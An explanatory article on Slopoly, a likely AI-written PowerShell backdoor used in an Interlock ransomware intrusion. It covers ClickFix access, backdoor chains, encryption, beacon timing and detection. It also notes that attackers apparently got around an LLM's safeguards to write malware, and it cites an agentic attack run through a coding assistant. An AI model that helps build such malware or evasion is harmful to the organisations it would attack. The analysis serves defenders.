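# Slopoly: the likely AI-generated malware IBM X-Force found in a Hive0163 ransomware attack

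## What X-Force reported and the terms needed to follow it

Slopoly is a malicious script that IBM X-Force, IBM's threat-research and incident-response team, found on an infected server during a ransomware attack in early 2026. Golo Mühr, a malware reverse engineer at IBM, described it in *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks*, published on March 12, 2026, according to IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026). Mühr judged that the script was probably written by a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and code and can write programs on request. The attackers belonged to Hive0163, X-Force's name for a cluster of criminals who extort organisations by stealing their data and encrypting their systems with a ransomware program called Interlock.

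Mühr is cautious about who or what wrote the code but much bolder about the implications. He calls the malware "likely AI-generated", says the analysis "strongly suggests" an LLM was used, and describes the script as "mediocre at best". Yet he also sees the start of a "fundamental shift" in the threats that defenders face. In one sentence he drops the "likely", calling Slopoly "AI-generated malware" and adding that attackers can now build such tools "in a fraction of the time it used to take". The Hacker News quoted that sentence, though its own reporter wrote of "suspected" AI-generated malware.

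### How a ransomware attack makes money

Ransomware locks victims out of their own files, usually by encrypting them, so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency, traces the history of the crime. Ransomware became a workable business in 2013, when the program CryptoLocker combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency. Criminals later moved from single computers to whole corporate networks, where one attack could support a much larger demand. From about 2018, companies got better at preparing for these attacks, and a company that can restore its files from a backup has little reason to pay for a key. Attackers therefore began to copy the data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it, which a backup can't prevent.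 Combining theft and encryption in this way is called double extortion.

Such an attack has several steps, which different criminals may carry out. First, someone breaks into the network, for instance with a stolen password or by tricking an employee into running a malicious command. Specialists called initial access brokers do only this step and sell the access to others. The attackers then install something that lets them come back, because they need time to explore the network, collect passwords, move between machines and find files worth stealing. They copy those files out of the network (exfiltration) before they start encrypting. Many victims notice nothing until the encryption starts.

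Interlock's operators follow this pattern. According to the July 2025 *#StopRansomware* advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and others, their ransom note does not include a price. It gives the victim a code and an address on Tor, an anonymising network, where the attackers state their terms and ask for Bitcoin. They threaten to publish the stolen files on a leak site if the victim refuses, and they have done so before. *Threat Actor Profile* (2026), from H-ISAC, the health sector's body for sharing threat information, describes them as a closed group, meaning that, unlike many competitors, they do not rent their ransomware to other criminals.

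Some gangs now extort victims without encrypting their data. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found encryption in 78% of the extortion cases in its 2025 data, down from more than 90% in earlier years, according to KBI Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*. But when attackers only stole data, just 15% of victims paid, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), which covers the incident-response firm's own cases from the second quarter of 2026. The median ransom payment that quarter was $150,000, but a handful of very large payments raised the average to about $1.9 million.

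Coveware's data covers only its own clients, but the NCSC had already called the conversion rate from victim to payment "quite low". A gang with a low conversion rate needs many attempts for each payment, so reducing the hours of skilled work per attempt makes its attacks more profitable. X-Force argues that AI reduces those hours.

### Backdoors, C2 servers, builders and PowerShell

The intruders used Slopoly in the middle of the attack, when they needed to keep their access. It is a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing remote access to a computer. In a backdoor of this kind, a client on the infected machine receives the attacker's instructions from a command-and-control (C2) server elsewhere on the internet. The client usually makes the first contact, because firewalls tend to allow connections from inside the network and block those from outside. At regular intervals it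 sends a short message, called a beacon, to report that it is still running. It also checks for commands, runs any it receives and sends back the results. The client also needs persistence, a way to start again after the computer restarts, such as an entry in Windows' list of scheduled tasks.

X-Force recovered only the client half of Slopoly, not the server half or the builder. A builder is a tool that generates configured copies of a malware client, each with its own identifier, server address and timing, so nobody has to edit them by hand. X-Force inferred that a builder existed because the client script contained a timestamp and fixed settings of the kind a builder fills in.

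The client is a PowerShell script. PowerShell is a command shell and scripting language that administrators use to automate routine work on Windows and other systems, so its presence on a server is not alarming. Because a script is plain text, anyone who finds one can read the programmer's comments and variable names, most of which disappear when code is compiled into an executable file. X-Force's case for AI authorship depends heavily on being able to read them, and Mühr concedes that compiled malware would be much harder to judge.

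Agnes Ramos-Beauchamp, another reverse engineer at X-Force, told IT Brew that even a simple PowerShell backdoor lets an attacker run commands, download more malware, steal data and spread through a network. But attackers have many alternatives to writing their own. Coveware saw C2 activity in 69% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, and most of it ran through legitimate or dual-use tools, such as the remote-support software that IT departments use. Hive0163 also had several custom backdoors before Slopoly, so another one adds only a limited amount to what the group could already do, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

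### AI-generated, AI-integrated and agentic

"AI malware" can mean several things, which differ in where the model is used and whether the attack would still work if someone switched the model off once the code was finished.

AI-generated malware is malware that a criminal has used an LLM to write, in whole or in part. Slopoly belongs in this category if X-Force is right about its origin, and Mühr classifies the case as "AI-driven malware development". The program on the infected server was an ordinary script that needed no AI service, so it would have kept beaconing even if an AI company had closed the attackers' account.

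AI-integrated malware needs an AI model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described PROMPTSTEAL, the first such program the group had seen in live operations. Hackers backed by the Russian government used it against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL carries requests in plain English instead of the list of commands that ordinary malware would carry. It sends the requests to an LLM on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and gets back Windows commands for collecting system information and copying documents, which it runs without any check. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a classification of AI threats by the security company, points out a trade-off for defenders. They cannot learn all the commands by studying the file, since the model may write different ones for each machine, but they can watch for traffic to an AI service, which Slopoly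 does not produce.

In an agentic attack, an AI model does part of the intruder's work. A person sets the goal, and the AI system scans the network, tries something, reads the result and decides what to try next. Sophos cites a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 as the fullest documented example. The attackers pointed Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at about thirty government and infrastructure targets. Without the model, such an attack stops unless a human takes over. Some attacks combine human work with an agentic loop from the start. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Marius Baciu of the security company Bitdefender described a ransomware operation of this kind in November 2026.

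These classes describe uses of AI, so one intrusion can involve more than one. Sophos places a campaign against Mexican government bodies under two headings, because the attacker had models write scripts and let an AI system carry out some of the steps. X-Force described no use of AI in the Hive0163 case apart from Slopoly.

Other firms classify this malware differently, which makes their statements hard to compare. Sophos uses nearly the same three classes but calls them AI-generated, AI-augmented and AI-orchestrated. *AI Malware*, from the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, applies its title term to any malicious software that depends on an LLM for its core development or its behaviour at run time, so Slopoly and PROMPTSTEAL would share a label. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) is broader still. Its 405 samples include cryptocurrency miners whose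 only connection to AI is "ChatGPT" in the filename. Only 12 of the 405 turned up on customers' computers. That figure undercuts many headlines about AI malware, but it has no bearing on Slopoly because the data from those computers ends in June 2025.

In X-Force's own division, Mühr treats AI-generated malware as the first stage of an arms race and groups agentic and AI-integrated attacks in the second. The second stage also includes models that make decisions while developing and testing a C2 framework. Under the run-time test, a backdoor produced this way would still count as AI-generated malware, however much freedom the model had in writing it. The stages are also not chronological. Google observed PROMPTSTEAL in June 2025, months before X-Force found Slopoly, and Mühr expects different groups to adopt these techniques at different times.

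### What X-Force claimed, and on what evidence

The X-Force report makes at least four claims that a reader can accept or doubt separately, but they are easy to conflate. For example, *AI-Generated Slopoly Malware Used in Hive0163 Ransomware Attacks*, a March 13 entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, has a summary marked as AI-generated. The summary refers to multiple "attacks", states as fact that an LLM wrote Slopoly, and says the malware enabled data theft. Mühr had reported Slopoly in one attack and said an LLM probably wrote it. X-Force could not tell what the attackers used the script for, because it recovered none of the commands they ran through it.

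X-Force's best-supported claim is that Hive0163 used Slopoly in a real attack. Investigators found the script on the server, and X-Force published a digital fingerprint of a redacted copy along with the address of the C2 server. X-Force says the script kept the attackers' access open for more than a week. Slopoly arrived late, when the attackers already had other backdoors in place, and Mühr suggests they were testing it in a live attack. That is plausible, but they may also have just wanted a spare backdoor.

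The claim that an LLM wrote the script rests on the style of the code, such as its heavy commenting. X-Force had no chat log or account record and could not tell which model the attackers had used. Mühr infers from the script's poor quality that the model was less advanced. Mühr also thinks the attackers got past whatever safeguards the model had, because the variable names made the malicious purpose plain. If a person wrote Slopoly, these two inferences would have no basis, but the account of the attack would not change.

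The claim about speed rests on different evidence, because X-Force did not time any of the work and Mühr does not say how long Slopoly took to make. The support comes from the falling cost of software in general and from Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). Unit 42's investigators had recovered scripts from another ransomware attack with unusually thorough comments and other signs of AI help, and Unit 42 concluded that running ransomware at scale now takes less of an operator's time. But Unit 42 also inferred the AI's role from the look of the code, so its report adds a second case of the same kind but does not include a measurement of the hours saved in either case. The claim could well be true of malware in general even if a human typed every line of Slopoly. An LLM could also have written Slopoly without saving Hive0163 much time, if the group then spent weeks getting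 it to work.

Analysts often work out who is behind an attack, a judgement called attribution, by recognising code they have seen before. Mühr expects this to get harder once gangs can write a new backdoor for each victim and throw it away afterwards, which the report calls "ephemeral malware". For the same reason, X-Force advises defenders to prioritise behaviour-based detection, which looks at what a program does on a system, over signature-based detection, which matches known files or code patterns. One incident cannot confirm this forecast, and X-Force's analysts differ in emphasis on what comes next. Ramos-Beauchamp told IT Brew that the malware's mediocrity was "likely temporary" and expected better-disguised scripts, while Mühr plays down any early gain in sophistication and calls the near-term effect "a numbers game". IBM and most of the other companies with relevant findings sell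 threat intelligence and detection services, so they may benefit from a forecast of upheaval.

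## How the attack unfolded

The only first-hand account of this intrusion comes from IBM X-Force, whose report leaves out the victim's name, industry and country. It gives the rough order in which the attackers brought in their tools, but no dates. Other investigators have described most of the same tools in other Interlock attacks, so the purpose of each one except Slopoly is fairly clear.

### A command the victim pasted

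The attackers got in through ClickFix, a trick that persuades people to infect their own computers. The victim lands on a web page that resembles a CAPTCHA, the test websites use to tell people from bots. The page copies a hidden command to the clipboard and tells the victim to complete the verification by opening the Windows Run box, pasting, and pressing Enter, which runs the attackers' PowerShell script.

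ClickFix needs no software flaw because a person launches the command, which Microsoft (2025) warns can get an attack past automated defences. The company first saw the technique in spring 2024, and a year later campaigns were targeting thousands of devices a day. Early versions sent people to PowerShell or Windows Terminal, where a warning about pasting several lines at once may have put some off. Attackers then switched to the Run box, probably counting on most people not knowing what it is for. Windows keeps a history of the commands that people successfully launch from the Run box, and investigators can read it afterwards. ClickFix was still in use in August 2026, when Microsoft (2026) described a campaign against Mac users.

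X-Force doesn't say how this victim reached the fake page. According to Microsoft, victims usually reach such pages through phishing emails, malicious advertisements or hacked websites. CISA reported that Interlock's operators had hacked legitimate websites and planted fake browser updates on them, which it called an unusual method for a ransomware group.

### From one machine to the network

The pasted script ran once, on one computer, and installed NodeSnake, malware built on Node.js, a legitimate program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. NodeSnake gave the attackers lasting access to the machine. It can set itself to restart after a reboot, contact a C2 server for instructions, and fetch and run other programs. It can also run single commands and return the output, so the attackers could already explore the machine. But IBM's *Interlock and Rhysida within the ransomware ecosystem*,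 a later report on the group's malware, describes NodeSnake's main role as downloading the programs used in the next stage of an attack.

This attack used InterlockRAT (RAT stands for remote access trojan), a more capable backdoor also written in JavaScript. It added a reverse shell and a SOCKS5 tunnel. With a reverse shell, the infected computer opens a connection out to the attackers and gives them a live command prompt. The SOCKS5 tunnel relays the attackers' network traffic through the infected computer, so the traffic appears to other machines to come from inside the network, and an internet-facing firewall no longer blocks it.

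NodeSnake gave the attackers control of one computer, and InterlockRAT meant they could move from it to others in the organisation. In Interlock intrusions generally, IBM saw them move between machines mostly by Remote Desktop, Windows' built-in remote-control feature. They started those sessions through InterlockRAT, which made the logins look local. The DFIR Report (2025) described an earlier InterlockRAT infection in which the intruders, at this stage, looked for computers whose names suggested they held backups, among other things. Backups can let a victim recover without paying the ransom.

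Both backdoors had a built-in list of C2 servers, most of them behind Cloudflare Tunnel, a legitimate service that hides a server's location. If defenders blocked one address, the malware could try the next.

The attackers then used the backdoor, apparently InterlockRAT, to bring in Slopoly and two legitimate utilities that an IT department might have installed itself. Advanced IP Scanner lists the devices on a network, which helps an intruder decide where to go next. AzCopy is Microsoft's tool for moving files to and from its Azure cloud storage. According to CISA, Interlock's operators have used it to upload stolen data there.

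Slopoly's contribution is less clear. It runs commands and returns the results, which NodeSnake and InterlockRAT could already do, and it has no tunnel of its own. But it operated independently of the other two. It connected to a different server, was written in a different language, and restarted through a scheduled task, whereas NodeSnake on Windows normally uses an entry in the registry, the system's settings database. A defender who deleted the JavaScript backdoors and blocked their servers could have left Slopoly running.

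### How Interlock locks the files

The ransomware arrived inside a loader called JunkFiction. Security software may recognise a known ransomware file, so the attackers compress and scramble it and hide it inside another program, which unpacks it in memory and starts it. A tool that wraps files this way is called a crypter. JunkFiction scatters its working code in small pieces among large amounts of meaningless code, which hampers both automated scanners and human analysts. It then writes the unpacked ransomware over the meaningless code. IBM notes that crypters need constant maintenance to avoid detection, and that criminals value people who can provide it. JunkFiction made the ransomware more likely to run but did not give the attackers access to more of the network. It is also much more carefully engineered than anything X-Force found in Slopoly.

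Interlock encrypts files on the computer's drives, leaving the system drive until last. It skips Windows' own folders and most program files, presumably so that the computer can still start and display the ransom note. If another program has a file open, Interlock can use a standard Windows function to close that program first. It leaves a copy of the note in every folder where it encrypts files.

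Interlock generates a new key for each file and encrypts the contents with AES, a fast and widely used cipher. AES is symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts, so a technician who found an unencrypted key on the disk could recover the file. Interlock therefore encrypts each file's key with RSA and normally attaches the encrypted key to the end of the file.

RSA uses a pair of keys. Anyone can lock something with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. Leaving out some padding that real systems add, RSA treats the file key as a number $K$ and computes

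$$W = K^e \bmod n$$

where $e$ and $n$ make up the public key and $W$ is the locked result. Getting $K$ back means computing $W^d \bmod n$, and $d$ is the secret that the attackers keep. The standard way to derive $d$ from the public numbers is to split $n$ into its two prime factors, which is far beyond a victim's means if $n$ is large enough.

The victim has the encrypted files, the encrypted file keys and perhaps a copy of the ransomware, but can't recover the files from these. Reverse engineering the ransomware yields the public key, which can encrypt file keys but not decrypt them. Someone who captured a file key from the computer's memory during the encryption would recover only one file, because each file has a different key. The attackers need to protect only the private key, which can decrypt every file key the program has produced. They use AES for the files because RSA is much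 too slow for large amounts of data.

The remaining ways to recover the files are backups, payment or a mistake in the attackers' code. Security researchers have sometimes broken ransomware by finding such a mistake, but X-Force reports none here. Interlock uses OpenSSL, an established open-source library, so a basic error is less likely than if Interlock's developers had written their own cryptography. X-Force did find one new option in Interlock, which saves the locked keys in a separate folder instead of attaching them to the files. A victim who deleted that folder while cleaning up might lose the data for good, even after paying.

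### Was Slopoly a trial?

Mühr compares the suspected trial to a live-fire exercise. X-Force suspects a trial because the attackers installed Slopoly late, when other backdoors were already in place. A group that badly needed a new backdoor would presumably have installed it sooner.

But Interlock's operators routinely keep more ways into a network than they need. In early 2026 Amazon's security researchers found a server where the group had left its tools exposed. AWS's *Amazon threat intelligence teams identify Interlock ransomware campaign targeting enterprise firewalls* describes a backdoor that the group had built in both JavaScript and Java. The attackers had also deployed ScreenConnect, a commercial remote-desktop program. AWS calls this "buying insurance", since if defenders remove one backdoor, another still works. H-ISAC also lists several custom and off-the-shelf remote-access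 tools in the group's usual kit.

Adding a backdoor late in an attack is not strange either. IBM followed another intrusion that would probably have ended with Rhysida ransomware, whose operators use some of the same malware as Interlock's. The intruders installed a backdoor called Supper. Five days later, while they still had access, they installed a second copy that reported to new servers. Supper had been in circulation since 2024, so they were very unlikely to be testing it. Mühr's two facts are therefore about as consistent with a spare backdoor as with a trial.

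The choice of tool is a better argument that Hive0163 was testing Slopoly. The group had stronger backups available, including Supper and ScreenConnect, so a mediocre new script was an odd choice unless someone wanted to see how it performed. But new code has one advantage as a backup, because security products have no signature for it yet. A backup channel is also a safe place to test a new tool, since the attack doesn't depend on it. Some mixture of testing and backup seems the most likely explanation, but this is a guess about motive, and the commands that might have settled it are missing.

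It also isn't clear what X-Force means by "late". Slopoly kept the attackers' access open for more than a week, so they didn't install it just before the encryption, unless it kept running afterwards. In an early Interlock case, Cisco's threat-research arm, Talos, estimated that the ransomware came about 17 days after the first infection. On that timetable, a backdoor that ran for just over a week before the encryption would have been installed around the middle of the attack. X-Force may mean only that Slopoly came after the other backdoors, which would slightly weaken the case for a trial.

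If the group was testing Slopoly, there is no sign yet that it adopted the tool. IBM's later report on servers where Hive0163 probably stored its tools lists backdoors including Sliver and SystemBC, as well as the group's own malware, but not Slopoly. AWS doesn't describe anything like it either. This is weak evidence, because IBM says its list is incomplete and a gang might use a throwaway script only once. Still, IBM's one-sentence summary of this same intrusion leaves out Slopoly, and the sequence it gives, from NodeSnake to InterlockRAT to the ransomware, makes sense without it.

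### What the record leaves open

Slopoly gave the attackers access for more than a week, but X-Force recovered no commands, and nobody has published evidence of how they used that access. X-Force also doesn't report how much data the attackers took, how many computers they encrypted or whether the victim paid.

X-Force never says that the stolen data left through Slopoly or because of it, but some press reports claim more than the evidence supports. SC Media's *AI-generated malware Slopoly used in Interlock ransomware attacks*, a brief based on a BleepingComputer story, says the backdoor kept access open for over a week, "facilitating significant data exfiltration". AzCopy seems the more likely route, because it is made for moving files and the same group has used it for this purpose before. Slopoly could have started an AzCopy upload, because it runs whatever command it receives, but so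 could either of the other backdoors.

The security journalist Pierluigi Paganini (2026) writes in *AI-assisted Slopoly malware powers Hive0163's ransomware campaigns* that the attackers deployed Slopoly, AzCopy and the scanner to widen their access and move through the network. That describes the scanner's purpose reasonably well but AzCopy's poorly, and it is a guess about Slopoly. The headline also refers to "campaigns", although Slopoly was observed in only one attack. The Hacker News was more careful and reported that the nature of the commands was unknown.

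The error affects how the OECD monitor classifies the case. An AI-generated explanation there calls it an "incident" on the grounds that the use of AI led directly to harm, including data theft. The extortion attack may well have done serious harm, but there were three backdoors in the network, and X-Force's evidence can't show that Slopoly caused the harm.

Outsiders can check only part of the account. CISA, AWS and others have independently documented NodeSnake, InterlockRAT or their close relatives, so the general outline of the intrusion is well supported. There is much less independent evidence about Slopoly. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal and a user on X captured the login page of its C2 server while the server was active, which supports X-Force's view that the script belonged to a larger framework. X-Force never recovered the builder and only infers that it existed.

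X-Force uploaded the script to VirusTotal with parts removed, perhaps to protect the victim, so other analysts can examine only what is left. X-Force also published a hash, a kind of file fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the file changes. The hash matches the edited copy, not the script that ran on the victim's server, so a company that searched its computers for that hash alone would miss the original.

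## What the Slopoly script does

When Slopoly starts, it collects the infected server's public IP address, name and current user account, and checks whether it has administrator rights. It sends these details and a session number to the C2 server in a short message, as a web request. IBM X-Force found that the script repeats this message, called a heartbeat, every 30 seconds.

Slopoly checks the server for a command every 50 seconds, on a separate timer. It runs any command it receives through the standard Windows command prompt and sends back the output. A command issued at a random moment would wait about 25 seconds on average, and at most 50, before starting.

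Slopoly also keeps a detailed log on the victim's disk. The log rolls over at 1 MB, which normally means that the program sets the full file aside and starts a new one. A log helps a programmer debug, but it also leaves evidence for investigators. X-Force doesn't explain why this one didn't reveal the attackers' commands. Perhaps the log never recorded them, or the relevant entries were gone.

### How it restarts

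Slopoly restarts through a scheduled task, which Windows can launch at set times or after events such as a restart or a login. The task is named "Runtime Broker", which imitates a legitimate Windows process, according to the security vendor Hive Pro's *AI-Assisted Slopoly Backdoor Powers Interlock Ransomware Intrusion*. The script is in a folder called "Runtime", inside the area where Microsoft software keeps shared data. An administrator skimming a list of tasks could easily miss it, though anyone who opened the task would presumably see that it launched a PowerShell script.

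X-Force doesn't say what triggers the task. Some tasks fire while the program they start is already running. The script's settings include a name for a mutex, a marker that Windows programs often use to prevent a second copy from starting.

Slopoly's location also meant, perhaps by accident, that the backdoor could have kept working after the ransomware locked the victim's files. Interlock skips the shared-data folder that contains the script, and it doesn't encrypt PowerShell scripts anywhere.

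### 4,608 contacts a day

A day has 86,400 seconds. If the server stayed on and neither timer slipped, Slopoly contacted its C2 server this many times a day:

$$\frac{86{,}400}{30} + \frac{86{,}400}{50} = 2{,}880 + 1{,}728 = 4{,}608$$

The script would make 32,256 contacts in a week of continuous running. Nobody has published a record of the real traffic, which would be lower if the machine was ever off and higher if the attackers ran many commands, because the script sends each result in a separate message.

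Slopoly could have sent far fewer messages. A request for a command already shows that the script is running, so one message could have served both purposes and cut the daily total to 1,728. *NodeSnake Malware Campaign* (Forret and Moller, 2025), a report for the security firm Quorum Cyber, describes a version of NodeSnake that contacted its server every 10 seconds to five minutes, depending on a setting the attackers could change. At the slowest rate, it would have contacted its server 288 times a day, a sixteenth of Slopoly's total.

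The number of contacts matters because encryption can hide a message's contents but not when it is sent. In *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026) tested how much timing helps a detector, using 62 recordings of real infections involving Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool that criminals often misuse. Adding nine measures of how often and how regularly a computer contacted each destination raised one model's F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.747 to 0.856. It raised a second model's score by only 0.013. Part of the benefit came from differences in the size of the recordings, so timing is a useful but unreliable clue.

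### What jitter would have changed

The Slopoly script contains a function for jitter, which is deliberate random variation in timing, but never uses it. *Malicious Overtones* (2019), a study of how to detect data theft from its rhythm, defines jitter using a nominal interval $T$ and a jitter factor $j$ between 0 and 1. Malware picks each wait at random between $(1-j)T$ and $T$. If Slopoly had used jitter with $T = 30$ seconds and $j = 0.2$, its heartbeats would have come 24 to 30 seconds apart.

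Using it would have defeated a detector that looks for a contact exactly every 30 seconds. But jitter weakens the regularity without eliminating it, which is why *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) advises defenders to examine how widely the intervals spread. One measure of spread is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their average. A perfect timer has a CV of 0. If the malware is equally likely to pick any wait in the range, the result is

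$$CV = \frac{jT/\sqrt{12}}{T(1-j/2)} = \frac{j}{\sqrt{12}\,(1-j/2)}$$

The interval $T$ cancels out, so the CV depends only on the jitter factor $j$. Jitter of 20% gives a CV of about 0.06, and even the maximum, $j = 1$, gives only 0.58. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of adaptive malware, flagged any process whose CV fell below 1.5. This caught all 15 malicious processes and wrongly flagged one of 15 harmless ones. No amount of this kind of jitter would have raised the CV of either Slopoly timer to that threshold. However, the sample was small and the study timed process activity on a computer, so the threshold may not apply to network traffic.

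Slopoly's bigger timing problem was probably how often it contacted its server. In *Malicious Overtones*, once jitter passed about 25%, the detector generally needed more connections, somewhere between 10 and 100. Slopoly made 100 in about half an hour. That test used simulated data theft rather than a heartbeat, but more connections always give a detector more intervals to compare. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues mention longer waits alongside jitter as ways for an attacker to avoid regular timing, and note that both reduce speed. If Slopoly had checked in once an hour, it would have made only 24 contacts a day, but the attackers might have waited an hour for each command to start.

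### Why "polymorphic" is the wrong word

Comments in the script describe it as a "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client". Most of that is fair, but the first word is wrong.

Polymorphic malware changes its own code from one copy or run to the next but keeps doing the same thing. The technique grew out of encryption, which virus writers first used to scramble each copy's body with a new key so that antivirus scanners could no longer match it. But each copy still needed a short piece of readable code to decrypt the body, and scanners could match that instead. Polymorphic viruses removed this weakness by mutating the decryption code in every generation, according to *A Survey of Stealth Malware* (2016). The body stayed the same, so a scanner could run the virus in a simulated computer and inspect the body after the virus decrypted it.

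Metamorphic malware goes further and rewrites its whole body. Augusto (2026), in *Metamorphism*, argues that this takes strong mathematical skills that few virus writers have. *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, treats "polymorphic" and "metamorphic" as synonyms for code that mutates each time it runs.

Slopoly doesn't fit either usage. It can't modify its own code while it runs, which is why Mühr rejects the label. X-Force also doesn't describe an encrypted body, decryption code to mutate, or a way for the script to copy itself.

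Any variation between copies would have come from the builder. Mühr thinks it may have given each client different random settings and function names, and says malware builders commonly do this. The settings included the two intervals, so another copy of Slopoly might not call every 30 and 50 seconds. Changes like these give each copy a new hash and defeat a signature that relies on a function name. They would not disguise the sequence of actions, since every copy would still report, ask for a command and run it. The comment calls the client polymorphic, though the word could loosely describe a framework that produces varied copies. X-Force recovered only one client, so nobody can compare two copies.

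Hive0163 could produce this kind of variation without Slopoly. AWS found that the group had altered most of the scripts and programs it prepared for different targets, so tools with the same function had different hashes.

### How mediocre is it?

Mühr calls the script "mediocre at best" technically, but also "fully functional". The table, based on descriptions by X-Force and IBM, compares it with the group's established backdoors, which helps explain the "mediocre" rating. "None described" means that X-Force mentions no such feature, though the script may still have had it.

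| | Slopoly | NodeSnake | InterlockRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs single commands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Live command prompt | None described | None described | Yes |
| Tunnel into the network | None described | None described | Yes |
| Command to change the contact interval | None described | Yes | Yes |
| Command to update itself | None described | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption of its messages | None described | Yes | Yes |
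| C2 servers | One address | A list | A list |

The missing commands matter less than the table implies, because Slopoly can run any command the attacker types. With the right instructions, it can download a program, replace its own script or delete itself. NodeSnake's built-in commands make these tasks easier. A live prompt and a tunnel are harder to replace, and an intruder who had only Slopoly would probably have used it to download another tool that provided them.

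Slopoly's dependence on one server is a more serious weakness. If a defender blocked that address, the script would have had no other server to contact. The group's Supper backdoor can receive new server addresses and save them to disk. A JavaScript backdoor that AWS recovered from the group tries its servers in random order, waits longer after each failure and encrypts every message with a different key.

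NodeSnake's early versions offer a fairer comparison with a new script like Slopoly than tools the group had been improving for a year or more. Forret and Moller analysed two versions from attacks on British universities, one from January 2025 and one from March. The January version couldn't run shell commands, which Slopoly could do from the start, but it already compressed and encrypted the data it sent, gave its files random names and could use several servers. By March its developers had added shell commands, scrambled the code to frustrate analysts and suppressed its error messages. Slopoly, by contrast, had readable comments and kept a detailed log.

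NodeSnake's persistence method was no more sophisticated than Slopoly's. It also relied on a familiar name, using a registry entry called "ChromeUpdater". "Mediocre" seems right for Slopoly as a whole, mainly because it did so little to hide itself or to survive a blocked server, though it was adequate for running commands.

### How it lasted more than a week

X-Force doesn't report what security software the server had or whether anything raised an alert, so why Slopoly survived is partly guesswork. It probably helped that security products had no signature for it yet, that PowerShell is routine on a server, and that the messages were small. If each exchange took a kilobyte, a whole day's traffic came to less than 5 MB.

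Regular contact with an outside server isn't necessarily suspicious, because plenty of legitimate software checks for updates or reports its status on a timer. The one false alarm in *Whetstones* probably came from an administrator's script, and servers run many of those. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues studied recordings of Cobalt Strike infections, and even there only 4.2% of the distinct connections between a computer and a destination were C2 traffic. If a detector examined 1,000 such connections, caught all 42 malicious ones and flagged one in 15 of the harmless ones, the rate in *Whetstones*, it would raise 64 false alarms, and three in five of its alerts would be wrong. This is only a rough illustration, because the two figures come from unrelated experiments. On a healthy network, an even larger share of the alerts would be false. A busy security team could easily ignore such a detector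 or turn it off.

Slopoly's week of access is weak evidence that it was stealthy. The defenders also failed to remove NodeSnake and InterlockRAT in time, so the victim's monitoring may have missed a noisier tool too.

The attackers may have switched off some of that monitoring. On servers that Hive0163 probably ran, IBM found a custom policy for Windows Defender Application Control, a feature that lets administrators decide which programs may run. The policy allowed PowerShell and the software that NodeSnake and InterlockRAT need, and it blocked components of Microsoft Defender and of Sophos's security product. X-Force doesn't mention such a policy in the Slopoly case, but on a machine that had one, even a script as plain as Slopoly would have faced little monitoring.

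## Who Hive0163 is

IBM X-Force calls the attackers Hive0163, and they call themselves Interlock. The two names refer to mostly the same people, but they are based on different kinds of evidence, and nobody has shown that the two groups match exactly.

### What a tracking label covers

Investigators seldom know criminals' names, so they track them by their malware, server addresses and habits, such as using AzCopy to steal files. When several attacks have enough of these in common, analysts group them into a cluster and label it. They may later merge or split clusters. Each company works from the attacks it investigated, so two companies' labels for the same gang may cover slightly different sets of attacks.

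Sophos calls the gang GOLD EMBRACE in *Interlock ransomware gang creates volatile situation*. According to H-ISAC, researchers first applied an older label, Chaya_002, to Interlock's early intrusions, then identified it as a traffic distribution system, which picks out suitable visitors to hacked websites and redirects them to malware. Interlock was using this system to reach victims. Sophos treats NodeSnake and Interlock RAT as two names for one malware tool, while X-Force describes them as two tools that share code.

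"Interlock" is the name on the ransom notes and the leak site, so the Interlock group is whoever runs that site and collects the ransoms. Outsiders can partly check this because this kind of Tor address is derived from a cryptographic key, and only someone with the matching private key can run a site there. In early 2026, AWS found a ransom note that led to a negotiation page on the same Tor address that H-ISAC lists for the leak site. A rival gang that copied the note would be sending its victims to Interlock to pay.

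Hive0163 could be wider than the Interlock ransomware group. In March 2026, X-Force described "several dynamic subclusters" with access to shared crypters, malware and ransomware, and noted that Hive0163's backdoors might also deliver ransomware other than Interlock. IBM's report on the wider ecosystem, which SOC Prime's *Interlock and Rhysida* (2026) covered on June 16, drops the distinction and refers to "Hive0163, aka the Interlock ransomware group". The distinction hardly affects the account of the Slopoly attack, which involved Interlock ransomware, but it matters more for inferring from one attack what everyone labeled Hive0163 can do.

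H-ISAC describes the group as closed, meaning only that it doesn't rent out its ransomware, and IBM sees no sign that it does. Sophos agrees, describing a small, dedicated team that writes its own malware and carries out its own attacks. X-Force's shifting subclusters can fit this description, because a gang can keep its ransomware to itself while sharing other tools and buying access from outsiders.

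NodeSnake sends a "vendor ID" when it first contacts its server, a possible sign of a looser arrangement. IBM thinks the ID may distinguish affiliates using the same C2 framework. It has found only two values so far, which could stand for two customers or for two teams in one gang.

### Relatives and suppliers

The known group most closely related to Interlock is Rhysida, a gang that has rented its ransomware to other criminals since at least May 2023. Cisco Talos suggested early on, with low confidence, that Interlock had emerged from Rhysida's operators or developers, because the two groups' methods and ransomware were similar.

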